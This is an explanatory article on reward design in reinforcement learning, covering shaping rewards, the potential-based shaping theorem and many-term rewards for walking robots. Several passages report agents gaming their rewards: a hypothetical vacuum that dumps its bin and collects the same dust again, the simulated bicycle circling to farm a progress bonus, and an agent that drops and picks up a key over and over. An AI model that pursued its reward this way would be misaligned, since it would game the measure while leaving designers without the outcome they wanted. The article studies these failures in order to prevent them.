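# Simple generic rewards and hand-tuned rewards in reinforcement learning

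## Rewards, environments and the behaviour they leave open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. Some designers add terms to the reward and adjust them until the agent behaves in the particular way they had in mind. Others write a short reward for the outcome alone, train the agent in many different surroundings and accept whatever behaviour scores well. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) drew this contrast in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, when they taught simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses.

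### The training loop

A robot vacuum cleaner learning to clean a flat illustrates the loop Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the current state of its environment, such as readings from the vacuum's bumper, wheels and dust sensor. It then takes an action, such as driving forward or turning. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a single number, which for the vacuum could be one point per gram of dust. The loop repeats until the episode ends, perhaps because the battery runs out or the vacuum falls down the stairs.

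A reward evaluates behaviour but doesn't show how to correct it. Course notes from the Gureckis Lab compare it to a class grade, which rises when a student does better but doesn't show how to answer any question. Similarly, a total of 40 grams doesn't show that the vacuum should have turned left at the sofa.

The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is the policy. In most current systems it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

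return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, affects behaviour but is easy to overlook when reading a reward. With γ = 0.99, a gram of dust 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a gram now. With γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, and the vacuum gains little reward by crossing a clean hallway to reach a dirty kitchen.

Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, run the agent's current policy for many steps and record the results. They compare the return that followed each action with the return the algorithm had predicted from that state, then make the actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable. The process repeats with the new policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used member of the family, also limits how far one update can move the policy. All of these methods depend on the agent trying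 a good action at least occasionally, since an action it never tries cannot become more probable through its results.

### What goes into a reward

Most rewards are sums of several terms, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. The vacuum's owner might want to save electricity and use this reward:

reward = grams of dust − w × watt-hours used

A small change in the weight w can reverse the best policy. Suppose the vacuum collects one gram per minute and uses one watt-hour to do it. If w is 0.9, each minute of cleaning earns 0.1 points, so the best policy is to clean. If w is 1.1, each minute of cleaning loses 0.1 points, so the best policy is to stay in the dock.

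A reward can also be sparse or dense. A sparse reward arrives rarely, for example one point when the whole flat is clean, while a dense reward arrives at nearly every step. The sparse reward is closer to what the owner wants, but an untrained vacuum that bumps around at random may never finish a flat, leaving the algorithm nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off in which simple completion flags can match the designer's intention but be too sparse to train on, while denser substitutes train faster but may lead the agent to pursue something else. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that rewards can arrive long after the actions responsible for them, or score a whole attempt without identifying which decisions helped.

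One remedy is a shaping reward, an extra signal F that the designer adds to the task reward R. The designer trains the agent on R + F but still judges it by R alone. Only some forms of F provably leave the best policy unchanged.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for each gram of dust it collects could dump out its bin and collect the same dust repeatedly. It would earn a high return while the floor stayed dirty, because the amount of dust collected is only a proxy for how clean the floor is.

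The designer also chooses the training conditions. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the network's starting weights. Several runs that differ only in seed show how repeatable a result is. Environment diversity is variation across episodes, here a different flat each time. Domain randomisation is a narrower technique for simulators that randomises physical properties, such as wheel friction or the vacuum's mass, so that the policy works across a range of them and is more likely to work on a real machine. A curriculum orders the conditions from easier to harder, such as empty rooms before cluttered ones.

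These conditions can lead an agent to learn behaviour that no reward term specifies. No term in the vacuum's reward refers to stairs, but a fall ends the episode, and the vacuum loses the reward for any dust it could still have collected. Turning away from the edge therefore raises the return. Behaviour is called emergent when no reward term specifies it and the agent learns it because it raises the return.

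### Many policies for one reward

Two robot vacuums can clean a flat equally fast, one in parallel rows and the other in a spiral, and earn the same return, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a mathematical study of inferring rewards from behaviour, allows that a reward may correspond to several policies and that there may be no canonical way to choose one. Near-ties probably matter more in practice than exact ties, because training rarely reaches the optimum and a policy that is one per cent worse may be much easier to find.

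Behaviours that earn nearly the same reward can look very strange. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, and its walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed up to one metre per second and low effort. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* collected clips of 67 learned policies on the benchmark's walking and crawling tasks. Nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This is weak evidence on its own, because the raters were two of the paper's authors. However, the paper also tested two handwritten policies, which hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these reached comparable reward. The reward itself therefore fails to separate walking and crawling from hopping and rocking, so the learning algorithm cannot be the only cause of the odd behaviour.

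In principle, a designer could write a reward that leaves no such freedom. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a short proof that any policy is optimal under some reward. The construction gives 0 for every action the chosen policy might take and −1 for every other action. If the policy has exactly one action for each state, any other behaviour earns less reward. But the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing this reward, so there is nothing left to learn. Hand-tuning puts some of that knowledge into the reward and leaves the rest to training.

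Two rewards with the same optimal policy can produce different learned policies if training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with about 10 million randomly generated reward functions, of which 5,000 had the target policy as their optimum. The researchers ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 10,000 steps under each of the 5,000. The rewards differed greatly in how quickly the learner's choices came to match the target policy.

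### What the environment and the algorithm decide

The trained policy depends on the learning procedure A, the environment M and the reward R, and changing any one of them can change the behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the result of running A in M under R as A_M(R).

Robot manipulation gives a clear example of a change in M alone. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on several assembly tasks with the same reward and the same weights. To put a drawer into a cabinet, the arm flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it in, never gripping it firmly. To screw a leg into a table, the arm picked up the leg, pressed it against the tabletop to get a better grip, and twisted it into the hole. The reward does not distinguish flipping from twisting,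 so the difference must come from the objects and their goal positions.

*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), a preliminary study using models that combine the economy and the climate, found that the learned policies depended heavily on the learning algorithm. One of the three algorithms struggled to learn at all within the training budget, so some of that dependence may reflect failed training more than a tendency of the algorithms to find different solutions.

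Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and changed the algorithm to make separate runs behave alike. They compared two policies from independent runs of one algorithm by averaging the difference between the probabilities the two policies give to each action, over the states that such policies tend to visit. A value of zero means the same behaviour.

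Hussing and colleagues start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, weighted by a temperature α. In the simplest version, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated return from that action. The policies from two runs can then differ sharply at a state only if their Q estimates are far apart relative to α. Hussing and colleagues prove that if α is at least the largest gap between the two sets of estimates divided by a constant κ, the divergence between the policies is at most 2κ. A run has no access to another run's estimates, so the method compares two estimators within the same run and raises α where they differ. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude. Performance was about as good as before, but learning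 was somewhat slower.

The task reward was the same before and after, so part of the variation between runs depended on the algorithm. But agreement between runs does not show that the learned behaviour is good. As the researchers point out, an algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that always found the same reward hack.

### Two ends of a scale

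A hand-tuned reward has terms and weights that designers adjust after watching trained policies, until a particular behaviour appears. A simple generic reward is short, specifies the desired outcome but not the behaviour that should achieve it, and stays the same across environments.

Few real rewards are entirely generic or entirely hand-tuned. Yin and colleagues describe their reward as simple and common to all their tasks, yet it has five terms: a bonus for success, a term for moving the object closer to its goal, a term for keeping the gripper near the object, a penalty for large or jerky actions, and a penalty for unsafe or physically invalid states. The number of terms is not enough to determine how generic or hand-tuned this reward is.

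It is more useful to test whether any term names the behaviour sought and whether the formula changes from one environment to the next. A term that rewards a walking robot for lifting each foot to a set height names a way of walking, while a term for distance covered does not. The robot arm's reward does well on both tests, though its gripper term weakens the result slightly by presupposing that the arm should approach the object. An effort penalty is an intermediate case on any robot, since it names no movement but rules out many.

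A simple reward can still prescribe behaviour or depend on hand-tuning. A single term for foot height, for example, prescribes the gait. A plain distance reward is hand-tuned in practice if somebody re-weights it for every new terrain.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call learned behaviour predictable may have any of four things in mind, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

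The same reward may not produce the same behaviour across seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies under two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, with three seeds each, and scored them on a behavioural measure called the dependence gap. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the accuracy runs alone span 0.18 and differ in sign. With only one policy per reward, either reward could have scored higher. Three seeds are also few, so the averages themselves are uncertain.

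They may mean that a person could foresee the behaviour from reading the reward, which is separate from whether runs with different seeds agree. If ten vacuums with ten seeds all learn to tip out their bins, the result is repeatable, even though the owner who wrote "one point per gram" did not foresee it. The reverse happens with rows and spirals, where the owner correctly foresaw a clean floor but could not have said which pattern a given run would produce.

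A third meaning is stability when the reward changes slightly. The vacuum that stops cleaning when w goes from 0.9 to 1.1 lacks this stability. Yin and colleagues report that performance on their tasks was largely insensitive to the exact weights. This is encouraging, but stable performance doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. A robot arm could succeed just as often after the weights change while moving in a different way.

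Finally, they may mean that the behaviour stays the same in conditions the agent did not meet in training. A robot vacuum trained in one flat may have learned a fixed route, which works there but makes it hit furniture in other flats. If it trains in a thousand flats, fixed routes score badly and steering by its sensors scores better. This is the main reason to expect that varied environments can replace some extra reward terms, but whether they do has to be tested.

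Three questions can therefore be put to any system trained in this way:

- How predictable was the learned behaviour, across seeds, from a reading of the reward, and under small changes to the reward?
- What did the designers have to specify, and where did they put it? A short reward can sit on top of a great deal of other design. Yin and colleagues needed no task-specific reward terms, but they started episodes from four families of prepared states, with 1,000 computed grasp points on the target object.
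- How well did the behaviour hold up in conditions that were absent from training?

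## The bicycle experiment and the theorem on shaping rewards

A shaping reward can speed up training, but it can also change which policy is best. The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The researchers wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

### Balancing, then riding to a goal

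The agent first learned only to balance, a stage Randløv (1998) explains in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step the agent received five numbers: how far the bicycle was leaning, the first and second derivatives of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, after which it started again from the same spot.

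The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the value of each action in each state. When a punishment arrives, it lowers its estimates for the final action and several before it, with smaller changes for older actions. This matters for a bicycle because the turn that caused a fall may have come many steps earlier.

In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. An agent counted as trained once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average over 40 agents. The punishment for falling is a simple generic reward because it identifies the outcome to avoid and leaves the riding technique open. Randløv considers this a large practical advantage, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which are bad, and needn't know the right action in any of them. She also thinks learning was slow partly because such feedback is rare.

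Riding to a goal was harder. The target was 1,000 metres from the start with no prescribed route, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and the agent used one neural network to balance and another to steer. A reward at the goal alone would probably have been too sparse to learn from, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a shaping reward for progress towards the goal. This reward did not penalise riding away from the goal, as FF (2021) points out in *Reward Shaping*, a set of study notes. The agent learned to ride in circles, which Bahrpeyma describes as collecting the shaping reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

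Randløv and Alstrøm report that they later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* describes how, about 20 years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to steer a bicycle without shaping. The need for a shaping reward therefore depended partly on the algorithms of the time.

### A loop that pays on every lap

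A version with three states shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the bicycle can be at points A, B and C, which are 300, 200 and 100 metres from the goal. From A it rides to B, and from B to C. At C it can ride on to the goal, which ends the episode, or turn back to A. Reaching the goal earns 5 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a progress bonus of 1 point for every 100 metres the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away.

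Each lap from A to B to C and back to A earns 2 points before discounting. With discounting, the first lap is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points, and each later lap is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times the one before it. Circling forever is therefore worth 1.9 / (1 − 0.729), or about 7.01 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points in bonuses and 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points for reaching it, a total of 6.76.

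Circling is the best policy under this reward, so a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably. Whether the bonus does harm also depends on the goal's value and on γ. If the goal were worth 6 points, riding straight there would earn 7.57 and the same bonus would do no harm. If γ were 0.99, circling would be worth about 67 points, and riding straight to the goal would be better only if the goal were worth more than 65. A designer can therefore tune the bonus to a safe size by hand and then make it unsafe by changing another setting.

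### The theorem and its proof

The bicycle's failure motivated a theorem, according to Bahrpeyma. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove that a shaping reward F leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has this form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. Φ, the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each state. The agent gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and loses reward for moving to one with lower potential. The designer can choose any potential, as long as it stays fixed and depends only on the state.

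The proof adds up the shaping reward over an episode that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so does every later pair. After n steps, only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

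If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies from that state stays the same, and the best policy remains the best.

For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal in hundreds of metres, so it is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal. This gives the following rewards for each move, not counting the 5 points for reaching the goal.

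| Move | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 1 = −1.7 |
| C to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |

Under the potential-based reward, the first lap is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.81 × 1.7 = 0.813 points, and circling forever is worth 0.813 / 0.271 = 3 points. Riding straight to the goal also earns 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 points of shaping reward. Both totals equal −Φ(A). Reaching the goal adds 4.05 points, so riding there is now worth 7.05 points, compared with 3 for circling.

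Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal. The progress bonus, for example, is harmless when the goal is worth 6 points but harmful when it is worth 5, so its safety depends on the task, while a potential-based reward is safe in any task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by working out the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

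### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but a training run usually stops before it finds one. Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original problem from the question of whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. The theorem answers the first, but theory offers much less guidance on the second.

The choice of potential can greatly affect how easy the problem is. Suppose the designer of the three-state problem knew the best possible return from each state, which is 4.05 at A, 4.5 at B and 5 at C, and used those numbers as the potential. The combined reward for each correct move would then be exactly 0, while an agent that turned back at C would lose 1.355 points. An agent that looked only one step ahead would ride straight to the goal. But the designer would have to solve the task before writing this potential.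 In practice, designers guess at the solution using whatever they know, such as the distance to the goal, and use that guess as the potential.

A badly chosen potential can ruin a training run even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to changing the algorithm's initial value estimates. If the potential rises as the bicycle gets further from the goal, the optimal policy is still to ride to the goal, but the agent starts with misleading estimates and may not unlearn them before training ends.

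Episodes that end also need care, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose the bicycle only has to stay upright, with a punishment of 1 point for falling. The designer uses potentials of 1 at A, 2 at B and 3 at C. Riding in circles forever earns no task reward and −1 in shaping reward. If the bicycle instead falls on its third step, at C, and the fallen bicycle keeps the potential of 3, the shaping reward adds up to 0.729 × 3 − 1 = 1.19 points. The punishment, after discounting, takes away only 0.81. Falling at C therefore earns 0.38 points in total, which is better than the −1 for riding forever.

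Giving every state that ends an episode a potential of 0 fixes this. The last step at C then gives a shaping reward of −3 before discounting, the total shaping reward returns to −1, and falling earns −1.81 altogether. Time limits can cause a similar problem, because when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the total shaping reward can include a term that depends on where the agent was when it stopped.

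The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma notes that later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but that the theory only partly covers the ways many current methods revise their shaping rewards.

### A test on a running humanoid

Researchers had mostly tested potential-based rewards on small problems such as grid worlds. Jeon and colleagues tried them on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds using ten leg joints. Their baseline reward had eight terms. Two rewarded the robot for following the commands closely, and the others discouraged problems such as jerky movements, high torques and falls.

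They then added three shaping terms, which rewarded the robot for keeping its body upright, keeping its body 0.6 metres above the ground, and keeping its legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. In the direct version, the robot earned each term at every step for good posture. In the potential-based version, they used the same three formulas as potentials, so the robot earned reward only for improving its posture and lost reward when it got worse. They trained ten policies with the baseline reward alone, ten with the direct terms and ten with the potential-based terms, and compared all thirty on the baseline reward.

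The potential-based terms barely sped up learning. All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 updates, with the potential-based group slightly ahead. But that group's return varied less across the ten runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the baseline.

The two kinds of shaping differed more clearly when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based terms worked across a much wider range. When the direct terms had large weights, the policies satisfied them at the expense of running well. The upright term hurt performance the most, because a running body sways and leans into turns. Even at the tuned weights, the direct height term held the robot at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' guess of 0.6. The potential-based policies ran at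 0.639 metres and scored slightly better on the baseline reward, so the guess was probably a little low.

The runs also show how a shaping reward can change behaviour without much effect on which policy is best. With the baseline reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this stance helped it avoid falling early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping removed it. By the theorem, the potential-based terms should not have changed which gait was best, so they probably helped by steering training away from a poor solution.

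The theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment, though. Training was unstable with the γ in the shaping formula, so the researchers set it to 1 there but kept the learning algorithm's discount factor at 0.99. As a result, the sum no longer collapses completely. If we ignore the ends of episodes, the direct version of the same term remains, at one hundredth (1 − 0.99) of its weight. This departure is small, which fits with the low sensitivity to weights. Still, the experiment covers only one simulated robot and three shaping terms.

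### Policy improvement as a constraint

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that preserving the optimal policy is the wrong aim for practical work. Designers add a heuristic reward, the paper's term for a dense reward that encodes ideas about how to do a task, because training on the task reward alone gives poor results. They want training to produce a better policy, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

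Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), trains two policies side by side. One of them, π_H, learns from the heuristic reward alone. The other, π, learns from both rewards under a constraint:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the expected return from the task reward and H the expected return from the heuristic reward. π may use the heuristic reward as long as it does the task at least as well as π_H, the policy that learns from the heuristic reward alone. To enforce this, the algorithm multiplies the task reward by 1 + α. It raises α when π does worse than π_H on the task and lowers it when π does better, so nobody has to tune the balance between the two rewards by hand. Each policy collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it.

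Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with five seeds per method. Experts had already heavily engineered the heuristic rewards for these tasks. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating a policy trained on those rewards alone. A potential-based version of the same rewards did no better than the task reward alone, which generally did worse than the heuristic rewards.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, however, since two rewards can share an optimal policy that training doesn't find with either. The heuristic rewards may also have made poor potentials, because some include penalties for actions and the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. Jeon and colleagues had better results, perhaps because their baseline reward already gave feedback at every step, whereas many of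 the 29 tasks give 1 point for success and nothing before it.

A second experiment tested rewards written by less experienced people. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and revised it after watching the trained policies. Two of the finished rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the performance achieved with the experts' reward, ordinary training on the students' rewards scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. HEPO did significantly better on nine of the twelve rewards. These results are good evidence that HEPO reduces the damage from badly weighted terms, though they come from only one task.

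HEPO would not necessarily have stopped the bicycle from circling. In the three-state example with the progress bonus, π_H circles and earns no task reward, so J(π_H) is 0. The constraint only requires π to earn at least as much task reward as π_H, so a policy that also circles meets it, and circling still has the higher combined return, 7.01 points against 6.76. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy.

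### Bonuses without a potential

Most shaping rewards in use are still plain bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 points for picking up a key, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had language models write shaping rewards for grid-world puzzles and simulated robots without requiring the potential-based form. The generated rewards leave out the correction for discounting and may include penalties for standing still, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. This point concerns only their own generated rewards, not how often such rewards lack the form in general.

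They also distinguish bonuses by how often the agent receives them. A bonus received only once per episode can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. A bonus received at every step is riskier, because the agent can get more reward by prolonging the episode than by finishing the task.

An agent that earns 0.2 points each time it picks up a key can keep dropping the key and picking it up again for as long as the episode lasts, like the bicycle going round its loop. A designer could remove this incentive with a small change, by instead assigning a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the agent holds the key and 0 to every other state. With γ = 0.99, the agent then earns 0.198 points for picking up the key, loses 0.002 for each step it holds it, and loses 0.2 for dropping it. Picking up the key and dropping it on the next step earns a discounted total of 0.198 − 0.99 ×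 0.2 = 0.

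## Many-term rewards for walking robots and how they are tuned

A humanoid robot commanded to walk at half a metre per second might match that speed equally well by striding, shuffling or hopping, but some of these gaits would wear out its motors or tip it over. Designers therefore often add reward terms for how the robot should move. *ULC* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 24 terms to train the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, squat, bend and hold its arms in commanded positions. Most of these terms are plain bonuses and penalties, which the theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover, so they can change which gait is best, as the designers intend.

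### The terms of one reward table

A human operator commands the robot's speed, turning rate, pelvis height, torso angles and arm positions. Fifty times a second, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and the robot earns or loses points under each term. Seven of the terms are:

| Term | Points per step | Effect on the gait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | Discourages standing still or drifting |
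| Pelvis height | exp(−error² / 0.16) | Discourages crouching without a command |
| Upright body | −5 × (roll² + pitch²) | Discourages leaning |
| Joint deviation | −0.3 or −0.15 × distance from the default angle | Discourages splayed hips and turned-in feet |
| Air time | 0.3 × seconds the raised foot has been in the air, up to 0.4 | Favours full steps over shuffling |
| Energy | −0.001 × mechanical power at the joints | Discourages violent or wasteful movement |
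| Action rate | −0.1 × squared change in the action | Discourages trembling |

The speed term gives 1 point for an exact match and less as the error grows. If the command is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that stands still earns 0.37 points per step. If the command is 0.2, standing still earns 0.85, so the robot gains little by walking. A stricter tolerance would fix this, but it would give an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from. If the tolerance were 0.01 instead of 0.25, standing still under the faster command would earn about a hundred-billionth of a point, and moving slightly would earn little more. The tolerance therefore needs tuning as well as the weight.

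The air-time term applies only while exactly one foot is on the ground, so hopping with both feet earns nothing. It also requires a commanded speed above 0.1 metres per second, so the robot has no reason to step on the spot when it should stand. On its own, the term would favour standing on one leg, which earns 0.12 points per time step once the foot has been up for 0.4 seconds, while taking continuous 0.4-second steps averages only 0.06. The speed term makes standing on one leg a poor choice, and a separate penalty of 1 point whenever both feet leave the ground discourages running, so the terms together nearly specify an ordinary walk.

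A foot one millimetre above the floor counts as being in the air, so many rewards also include a foot-clearance term, which Sun and colleagues' reward lacks. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated training environments, multiplies the squared error in foot height by the square root of the foot's horizontal speed. A planted foot therefore gets no penalty, while a foot that skims forward just above the floor gets a large one. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot, sets the target height at 8 centimetres.

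Two terms cover posture. A robot that holds its pelvis 20 centimetres too low earns 0.78 points instead of 1 for height, and one that leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) loses 0.2 points. The penalty for leaning relaxes when the operator commands the torso to bend. The joint-deviation term discourages postures such as inward-turned legs, which Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid learned without such terms.

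The energy term multiplies each joint's torque by its speed, so it does not penalise holding a crouch, which takes a lot of torque but involves no movement. *MASH* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalises squared torque on its humanoid, which discourages violent kicks, as the energy term does, but also penalises a motionless crouch.

The action-rate term penalizes changes between successive motor commands. If the targets for ten joints each changed by 7 degrees at every step, the robot would lose 0.25 points per step, a quarter of what it can earn for speed. Without such a penalty, a policy might learn to shake the joints rapidly in simulation, where motors don't wear out.

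The robot loses 200 points when it falls. The terms for following commands and for keeping its weight over its feet add up to at most 5.75 points per time step, so the penalty equals the most they can give in about 35 time steps, or 0.7 seconds of walking. Sun and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so a robot that falls early can also lose up to about 575 points of future reward. The 200-point penalty probably matters most early in training, when a clumsy robot may lose more points than it earns at each time step. Without the penalty, such a robot could improve its return by falling quickly.

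### How one weight reverses the order of two gaits

Suppose the G1 has learned two ways to walk at 0.5 metres per second. One is a shuffle, with steps of 0.1 seconds and feet that drag slightly. The other is a stride, with steps of 0.4 seconds, that uses 50% more power. The measurements are invented, but the weights come from Sun and colleagues. The example leaves out terms that score both gaits equally, except for the speed term.

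| Term and measurements | Shuffle | Stride |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: both 0.1 m/s off | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Air time: average 0.05 s and 0.2 s | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Foot sliding: 0.04 m/s and none | −0.010 | 0 |
| Action rate: squared change of 0.10 and 0.15 | −0.010 | −0.015 |
| Energy: 40 W and 60 W | −0.040 | −0.060 |
| Total per step | 0.916 | 0.946 |

The stride earns 0.03 points more than the shuffle. If a designer triples the energy weight to 0.003, perhaps to save the battery, the shuffle earns 0.836 and the stride 0.826. The two gaits earn the same at a weight of 0.0025. Reducing the air-time weight from 0.3 to less than 0.1 would also make the shuffle earn more than the stride.

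When the energy weight is much higher, above about 0.0147, the best policy is to stand still regardless of the command. Standing still earns 0.368 points for speed and uses no energy under this formula, because the joints don't move.

The highest available score falls smoothly as the energy weight rises, even at the two switches in behavior. This is one reason designers need to watch the robot as well as the score, since they could otherwise miss the change from a stride to a shuffle.

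### The tuning loop

Designers usually tune such a reward by training a policy, watching it in simulation and looking for faults. If the feet drag, the designers might raise the weight on foot clearance. If the robot then stamps, they might add a penalty for hard landings and train again. Liu and colleagues describe this work as labour-intensive and dependent on expert knowledge. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

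The size of a weight is a poor guide to how much its term matters. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* uses a weight of only −0.00002 for foot force, but the term squares the force, so a push of 200 newtons on one foot lowers the reward by 0.8. Designers have to look at each term's contribution during training, and that contribution changes as the robot learns.

Much of the tuning is done for the real robot. In *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023) trained ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. One reward worked on every terrain in simulation, but they changed some weights from terrain to terrain to get elegant motion on the real robot. They penalised aggressive movement more strongly for the stones and beams, and added a further penalty on torque for the beams. The tuning made the robot's movement smoother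 and reduced the strain on its hardware. The robot then reached 2.5 metres per second or more on real stones and beams.

Zhang and colleagues removed one bad gait by changing the training terrain rather than the reward. When training began on wide beams that gradually narrowed, the robot learned to crawl, which worked until the beams were too narrow for its next step. They replaced the beams with two rows of stones that gradually merged into one, which led the robot towards a gait like a catwalk model's.

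Long reward tables remained in use in 2026. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* has 14 terms. The largest weight, 10, is on a gait term that rewards some pairs of feet for moving together and others for moving at different times, while the term for following the commanded speed has a weight of 5. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) has terms for air time, foot slip, foot clearance and smooth contact with the ground. Its air-time term reverses when the commanded speed is zero, so that the robot is rewarded for keeping its feet down.

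Weights for the same robot and task can also differ between simulators. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots, lists nine reward terms for teaching the G1 robot to walk on rough ground in two physics simulators. The penalty for tilted feet has a weight of 20 in one and 5 in the other, and the action-rate penalty has a weight of 4 in one and 2.5 in the other. Other settings also differ, including the sensor noise, so this comparison doesn't show that each simulator needs its own weights.

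Another approach puts the desired gait into a reference motion. *FORGE* (Ghansah, An and colleagues, 2026) first trained a policy to generate movements for a simplified model of the G1, then trained a second policy to make the full robot follow them. The robot ran forwards at up to 2.8 metres per second and hopped on one leg. A clock in the simplified simulator controls when each foot may touch the ground, so the designers set much of the gait outside the final reward.

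### What tuning does to predictability

A reader of Sun and colleagues' table can predict that the robot will probably walk rather than run and keep its hips near their default angles. A reward for speed alone would support neither prediction. Stride length is harder to predict because it depends on a compromise between air time, energy and other terms, and nobody knows before training how much energy each gait will use. In practice, designers often learn what the robot will do by watching it.

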